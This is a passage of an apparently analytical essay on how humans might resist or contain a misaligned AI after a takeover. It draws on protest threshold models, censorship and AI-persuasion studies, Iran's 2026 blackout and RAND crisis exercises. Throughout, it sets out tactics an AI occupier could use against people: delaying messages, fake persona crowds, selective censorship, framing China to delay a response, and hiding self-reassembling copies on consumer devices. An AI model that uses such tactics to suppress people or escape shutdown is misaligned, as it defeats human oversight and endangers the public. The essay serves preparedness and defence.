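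*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the goal should be to strengthen defense either way. That makes sense while people run the networks, but after a takeover the AI would inherit the repaired software, strong encryption and alarms, and people would have to break in. For example, closing every remote route into a power company's control system would make it much harder for an AI to seize, but just as hard for people to take back afterward.

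This is a reason to choose hardening measures carefully, but not a good one for leaving networks insecure. A flaw left open for a future resistance would also be open to the AI attempting the takeover, which would probably find it first. Hand-operated valves and switches avoid this problem because they favor whoever is standing beside them, whereas better passwords and faster repairs favor whoever already controls the software.

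## Experiments on persuasion and mass protest

People who could not break into an AI occupier's networks could still refuse to work for it, but this would hurt the occupier only if many people joined. Someone who strikes alone loses his rations and changes nothing. The occupier may be unable to punish half a city, so a strike that large may succeed. Each person therefore has a reason to wait for others to start, which social scientists call a coordination problem, and people can go on obeying a ruler for decades even when nearly all of them hate him.

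Repression also hides how many people would like to join protests. *Now Out of Never* (1991), a paper by the economist Timur Kuran on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, argues that people conceal their opinions when honesty is dangerous, so everyone overestimates the ruler's support. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them.

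### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window first. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

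If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window and nobody would join in. Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

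r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. The average threshold isn't enough to predict where that happens. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all do if it is slightly higher.

An AI occupier could exploit this fragility without arresting or persuading anyone. In the original crowd of 100, it could delay the message telling the person with threshold 40 that 40 others had joined. The protest would stop at 40 people until the message arrived, and by then some of them might have gone home.

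Real crowds probably depend less on any one person. Suppose there are 200 people, two at each threshold. The two with threshold 0 act first and bring in the four people with thresholds 1 and 2. Those six bring in eight more, and those fourteen bring in another sixteen. To stop the growth, the AI would have to hold back four people after the first step, eight after the second, or sixteen after the third. It would have to act early, when it would have had the least time to identify the people who mattered.

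Finding these people would be difficult, since they may not know their own thresholds. Friendships make this harder. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 out of 100 people rioting. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of whom have joined, and friends influence him twice as much as strangers. He reacts as if 63 out of 120 people were rioting, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

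The AI could avoid the problem by hiding participants from everyone. If it hid half of them, the crowd of 200 would become as fragile as the original crowd of 100, and holding back any one person would stop it from growing. If it hid 60 percent, the first two people would have less influence than one visible person, and nobody would join them.

### Marching in Hong Kong

People may also stay away because they expect a large crowd. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this with students in Hong Kong before the city's annual pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others in the study they thought would. The day before, they told a random two-thirds of the students that 17 percent planned to go. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students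 completed all three surveys.

The information raised expected turnout by about 4.5 percentage points among students who had guessed too low, and made them less likely to march. It lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high, and made them more likely to march. Granovetter's model predicts the opposite. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have felt less needed in a large crowd or feared that it would provoke the police. Marching in a small crowd may also have been a better way to show friends their commitment.

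Only about 37 students, or 3 percent, marched, so the finding depends on the choices of very few people. The march was also a yearly event in Hong Kong, which still protected freedom of association at the time. Cantoni and colleagues think people may be more likely to follow the crowd in a single protest that will end with either the dictator or the movement defeated. A general strike against an AI occupier seems closer to that situation, while small monthly strikes might resemble the Hong Kong marches.

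The occupier could find out which pattern applied by giving randomly chosen people different turnout estimates and observing who took part. It would then know whether to exaggerate or understate turnout.

Taking part in one protest can make people more likely to join the next. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a march. These students were more likely to attend another march a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. Preventing the first small protest might therefore prevent some later ones.

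### Social networks and censors

In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied how the Russian social network VKontakte affected protests. Its founder had been a student in St. Petersburg, and the network spread early to the home towns of people who happened to study there with him. This let the researchers separate the network's effect from other differences between cities. After the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011, 10 percent more users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

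VKontakte did not make people more critical of the government, so it probably increased protest mainly by making it easier to organize. Cantoni and colleagues point out that such studies can't show whether people protest because they learn that others will attend, when and where to go, or how bad things are. An AI occupier using a social network to discourage protest would need to know which of these mattered.

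China's censors seem to have focused on organizing too. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often stayed up, but posts about events that could bring people into the streets tended to disappear, even if the posts supported the government. They confirmed the pattern in a 2014 experiment by submitting their own posts to 100 sites. Chinese censorship has since become stricter, so critics may now have less freedom.

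An AI occupier could likewise delete only news of strikes and let people complain, which would help it learn what they were angry about. Another tactic is to change the subject. In a 2017 study, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts praised the country or distracted readers, and few argued with critics.

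Giving people a way around censorship may achieve less than opponents of censorship hope. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. About half never used the tools, and very few of the others visited foreign news sites. When the researchers encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government. They told their roommates only a little of what they had learned. A resistance movement that smuggled in honest news might also have to persuade people to read it and pass it on.

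### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI occupier could also try to talk people out of resisting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring arguments to each person, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

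Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win £1,000.

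| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best survey workers from a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. AI also did better at raising real money. Each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased it by 7 pence.

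The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims a persuader made was the best predictor of persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. A person might absorb fewer claims in a face-to-face conversation, though nobody tested this.

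Most of the persuasive effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. In the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

An AI occupier could repeat the conversation. The discussions lasted 14 minutes on average, so one copy working around the clock could hold about 100 a day. About 82 million copies could talk to everyone on Earth daily, well below the 300 million that Karnofsky imagined. No one knows whether repeated conversations would keep adding to the effect. If each conversation's effect faded at a steady rate and the effects of monthly conversations added up, opinions would eventually shift by more than 70 points on a 100-point scale.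 That seems implausible, because people would reach the end of the scale or stop listening.

### One AI pretending to be a crowd

An AI may not need to persuade people one at a time if it can make them believe that nobody else will act. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas with their own histories and writing styles. The personas could join online communities, adapt to their members and create a false impression of agreement. The paper mainly describes what the technology makes possible and does not measure its effect on protest.

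In the threshold model, a fake crowd might discourage people from joining a strike just by staying silent. Suppose 50 members of an online group of 100 announce that they will strike. If 100 fake personas join the group and announce nothing, the visible share of strikers falls from 50 percent to 25. Real members whose thresholds lie between 25 and 50 percent no longer see enough support to join.

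People who learned about the personas might stop trusting any online display of opinion. That would protect them from fake loyalty, but they would also ignore real strikers. They could still rely on acquaintances they met in person, whom the AI would have to recruit or threaten. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI only against strangers, and they caution that its advantage in persuasion may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

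### Iran without a network

Authorities can also cut off communication altogether, as Iran did in January 2026. According to *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (Almasi, 2026), the unrest began in late December with coordinated strikes in Tehran's Grand Bazaar and spread to more than 30 provinces. Shopkeepers don't need a phone to see that other shops have closed, which may have helped the first strikes spread through the bazaar.

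At first the authorities mostly slowed or interrupted connections in particular districts. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes phones that appeared to be connected even though almost no data got through. An AI occupier could use the same method much more selectively, and its targets might blame a bad network.

As the protests grew on January 8, the government cut nearly all internet access, along with mobile and landline phone service. It began restoring selected services about nine days later and broader access on January 27. In mid-February, internet traffic was still at 59 percent of its earlier level.

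The blackout can't show how a movement starts without a network, because the protests were already nationwide when it began. It is also hard to tell how much the blackout reduced the protests, because it hid the streets from outside observers and coincided with a deadly crackdown. If people stayed home, fear could explain that just as well as the lack of phones could. The head of a Norway-based rights group told Middle East Eye that security forces killed protesters with live ammunition after the shutdown. An American rights group had counted 2,435 dead protesters and 18,470 arrests by January 15, according to the think tank CFR.

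Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on January 28, 2011, and protests spread to more parts of Cairo. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) argues that the shutdown helped spread them by disrupting people's routines and forcing them to go outside for news. But the protests may have spread anyway, because organizers had already called a large protest for that day, a Friday, when many people would be gathering at mosques. A shared custom like Friday prayers lets people agree on a time and place without a network, though an AI occupier would also know the custom.

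Cutting communication also divides one large crowd into many small ones. Granovetter imagines groups of 100 gathering at random in a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds. About 37 percent of the groups would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent would have one starter but nobody willing to be second, so more than half would fail immediately. But if each gathering had a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. An AI occupier that cut the network would make it harder for a protest to spread, but it would still have to watch every town.

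The blackout was expensive for Iran's government too. Filterwatch cites losses of about 5 trillion tomans a day, roughly $35 million at the market exchange rate, and says about 10 million people depended on digital services for their livelihoods. Ray Takeyh, an Iran expert at CFR, says the government had used shutdowns sparingly because of the economic damage. Officials and loyalists kept their access, some through special SIM cards.

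Losing a district's network would cause similar problems for a dependent AI, because it could not direct repair crews there through earpieces. It could give the crews special devices, as Iran did for its loyalists, but people could then steal or share them. A self-sufficient AI would mainly lose information, such as the location of people's phones.

Iranians found some ways around the blackout. According to Filterwatch, volunteers shared satellite internet terminals with thousands of people, and a messaging app on the country's domestic network served hundreds of thousands. Filterwatch's account describes the domestic network as shut down in one passage and running in another, so it is unclear how long the app worked. An AI occupier that controlled the satellites and the domestic network could close both routes.

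### A seizure of power that everyone sees

An AI that seized power openly might lose the advantage of keeping people uncertain about each other. If every screen in a country announced that AI was now in charge, people would know about the takeover and know that their neighbors knew. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one person rioted, a shock that lowered everyone's threshold by one would bring in all 100. The AI couldn't stop this by delaying a message, because everybody would already have seen the reason to act.

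An obvious attack can unite people quickly. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 37 percent shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 to 90 percent that May. Many people volunteered to fight or to supply the army. But they had a working government to rally around, and early successes gave them reason to think they could win.

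France in 1940 is less encouraging. The German invasion was just as visible, but the army collapsed within weeks, and many French people welcomed Marshal Pétain's armistice because further fighting seemed hopeless. An AI occupier that revealed itself by disabling a country's army in one night might likewise raise people's thresholds for resisting more than it lowered them.

Unity would also be hard to maintain. People might agree that the AI should go but disagree about whether to risk their food supply to remove it. If the AI restored electricity and offered good rations to anyone who returned to work, the number of people willing to strike could fall again within days. The best moment for mass resistance might therefore come before people had time to organize it.

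### From paid volunteers to captive audiences

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers who could leave a conversation early and had other sources of news afterward. An AI occupier might require people to talk to it to receive food or medical care, and it could remove any source that contradicted it. The effects of its arguments might fade more slowly than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, if they faded there partly because participants heard other views. If participants instead forgot what they had heard, controlling the news would make less difference.

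People under occupation would also have stronger reasons to distrust the speaker. The debates were about British policies, on which many participants had no firm opinion, and donating up to £1 to charity is far easier than accepting permanent rule by an AI. Someone whose brother the AI had killed would probably be much harder to persuade, though no experiment has tested anything like this.

Nazi Germany offers some evidence about a controlled information environment. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker radio reception. After the Nazis took over the radio, it helped them recruit party members. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history and backfired in historically more tolerant places. An AI could test its messages on each town and drop the ones that backfired, which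 the Nazis had no quick way to do.

Propaganda can also discourage resistance without convincing anyone. Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students for *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) and found that those who knew the government's propaganda best were not more satisfied with the government, but they considered it better able to keep control and were less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't prove that the propaganda caused this, but it suggests people might give up on resisting an AI occupier even if they believed nothing it told them.

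## Crisis exercises with government officials

Governments would probably have a chance to stop a misaligned AI before anyone needed to organize a strike against it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND in which participants played American officials who had to advise the president about insurgent AI agents.

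### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

In the first turn, an unknown attacker has targeted self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks.

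The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, so the participants have to guess the agents' goals.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The fourth group was all officials, but the third had one official and nine junior analysts. The results therefore partly show how analysts think officials would behave.

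### Three suspects

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses conflicted, because mobilizing against China would have made it hard for the United States to get China's close cooperation.

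A misaligned AI could exploit this by leaving evidence that pointed to China. Even if the evidence didn't persuade anyone, it could delay a decision. Suppose the agents control 1,000 machines at first and the number doubles every day. After a week of investigation, they control

1,000 × 2^7 = 128,000 machines.

If the number doubles every two days, they control about 11,000.

Some defenses don't require knowing who the attacker is. In July 2026, Hugging Face cut off the agents that had broken into its network. A week later, OpenAI realized the agents were its own. The RAND participants looked for similar measures, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Every group also wanted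 a private channel to the Chinese government to be in place already when the crisis began.

### What to unplug

Every group questioned whether the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. The government would first have to know which machines were in use, then coordinate with the many companies that made or ran them, including some abroad. Participants wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, and asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first. Because they had no such list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers whole sectors, such as energy and health care, so it would be little help in choosing between two water plants.

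Some participants proposed building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a compromised machine might ignore an order sent over a network. Two groups worried about security and civil rights, because whoever controlled the switches would have power over other people's property.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using an electromagnetic pulse. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to coordinate any of this.

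### Civil defense or vigilantism

Two groups discussed how the public would react. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic, but in the second they considered that people might act on their own. Some participants thought the threat might justify a kind of civil defense, in which civilians could even destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that civilians might make the damage worse and wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need to communicate well with the public.

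The objection is strongest while a government is still organizing a response. Someone who smashes a delivery robot might destroy one that was bringing medicine to a hospital, and officials might mistake the damage for part of the AI's attack. After the government has lost control, there is no official response to disrupt, but destroying the robot could still keep needed medicine from the hospital.

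Officials might also mistake early resistance for foreign aggression. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a game, run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits Americans' fears about AI safety and jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. If people tried to stop a real AI takeover before officials could tell these apart, their own government might treat them as foreign agents, particularly if it was taking advice from the AI.

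### A government-backed model in Europe

RAND Europe ran similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each playing cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. The government then loses most of the influence it had when it was dealing with only one company.

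The attackers were human criminals, so these exercises provide little evidence of how officials would respond to a rogue AI. But they suggest that officials could remain confused even after identifying the attacker. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Like the American groups, they didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model could do.

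Acting against FlowGPT's developer was politically difficult too, because the government had publicly funded it and would have to admit a mistake. Officials might be similarly reluctant to act against a misaligned AI made by a national champion.

### The window for early action

Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period when a capable AI has begun to operate on its own but has not yet set up backup copies and equipment in many places. During this window, people may still be able to stop the AI by cutting off computers and networks they can identify. In the second turn of the Robot Insurgency exercise, the window has already closed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone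 detects the danger.

People can act quickly on a problem when those who notice it also own the machines. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test, ended the runs, and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. This was much easier than stopping a takeover, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and they had not escaped its test environment. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much stronger regulation, probably only AI developers could stop a hostile AI while the response could still be limited to a single data center.

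Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts power, water or banking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, but the Tom's Hardware article gives no results.

### Assumptions that keep recovery possible

Gruetzemacher wants experts to list everything that must remain true for people to be able to regain control after an AI has escaped it. He gives two examples:

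- Robots stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorization. The robots' hardware enforces this, so new software can't override it.
- People can physically shut down all large-scale power generation and distribution, and hacking can't prevent it. Restarting the power requires two people to prove their identity in person.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that both examples have limitations and need more technical detail. They rely on the argument in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. He aims to leave the AI with only uncertain methods, such as deceiving the person beside the switch, which might fail or expose it.

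Restoring the power safely could be harder than cutting it. In one of his examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people seem to be lifting restrictions. He thinks the surest protection would be to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. A shutdown that officials expected to last three days could therefore last months, so he also wants countries to stockpile food and medicine.

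These preparations affect when a shutdown is worth the risk. Suppose it would kill C people, a takeover would kill D, and the shutdown has a chance s of preventing a takeover. It saves lives on average if the probability of a takeover is higher than

C/(s × D).

If a shutdown would kill 100,000 people, a takeover would kill 10 million, and the shutdown would work half the time, then shutting down would be expected to save more lives than it took when the chance of a takeover was above 2 percent. If stored food and emergency generators reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 20,000, that threshold would fall to 0.4 percent. This supports Gruetzemacher's claim that leaders would be more willing to act if they knew the public could cope.

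But he wants officials to be extremely confident of the threat before they shut down a whole country's power, because doing so over a false alarm would kill people. He concedes that they may not reach that confidence quickly. His framework also leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control, which is where the RAND groups had the most trouble in the first turn. It doesn't cover international coordination, although an AI with copies in several countries could survive a shutdown in one of them.

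### Preparations for before and after

A government acting early can still give orders to companies, engineers and police, while a resistance movement has to work in secret, usually without access to the equipment. Some preparations would therefore help a government much more than people after control was lost. The movement does have the advantage of probably knowing who its opponent is, unless the AI occupier rules through a human government.

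| Preparation | Use to a government acting early | Use to people after control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to trace an attack quickly | Choosing the right response | Little, if the AI rules openly |
| A channel to China | Coordinating a shutdown of networks | None, if the AI controls both countries |
| Regular authorization for robots | Stopping hijacked robots | None, once the AI issues the authorization |
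| Physical shutdown of power | Containing the AI | Some, if people can reach the controls |
| A list of equipment to disconnect | Saving time | Some, though the AI may have it too |
| Communications outside the main networks | Coordinating the response | High, if the AI doesn't know about them |
| Stored food and medicine | Making a shutdown survivable | High, because strikers can hold out longer |

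The details could still matter a great deal. A government might prefer a few large food warehouses, because it could send supplies where people needed them most. An AI occupier could seize those warehouses in a day, so food stored in millions of homes would be more useful to strikers. An emergency radio network run from one headquarters might work well for a government but be easy for an occupier to take over.

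*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks by rivals. But backup power and spare data centers would also make a misaligned AI harder to shut down, unless people kept a physical way to disconnect them.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the American government decide in advance what would trigger an emergency response, make clear which agency is responsible for what, and hold regular drills to find weaknesses. Unlike a tabletop discussion, a drill could test whether staff can shut down a power station by hand.

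### An opponent that follows a script

Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of these games as preparedness rather than prediction. They are good at revealing missing plans. For example, a game might show that a dozen experienced people can't say who has the authority to disconnect a water plant, a question that should be answered before a crisis.

Four runs are too few to show how common a problem is. A concern that only half of all such groups would raise still has a 1 in 16 chance of coming up in all four. The participants also presumably knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they may have suspected a rogue AI sooner than real officials would. But real officials would have staff to consult and more than two hours to think.

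More runs would help with some of this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs and 119 participants for RAND's exercise on an AI-generated virus. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total across all scenarios in the hundreds. But no number of runs can show who would win if the AI side only follows a script. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the agents spread and took over factories in the second turn whatever the participants had recommended in the first. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the scenario already assumed that the agents were everywhere.

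RAND plans to give some future groups new abilities, such as tracing the attack quickly. Comparing these groups with earlier ones could show whether better information leads to faster or more consistent decisions. To test whether those decisions would work, RAND would need an opponent free to respond to them, as Van Riper was in the first days of Millennium Challenge. A person or a current AI model could play that part, but might not think of what a more capable AI would do.
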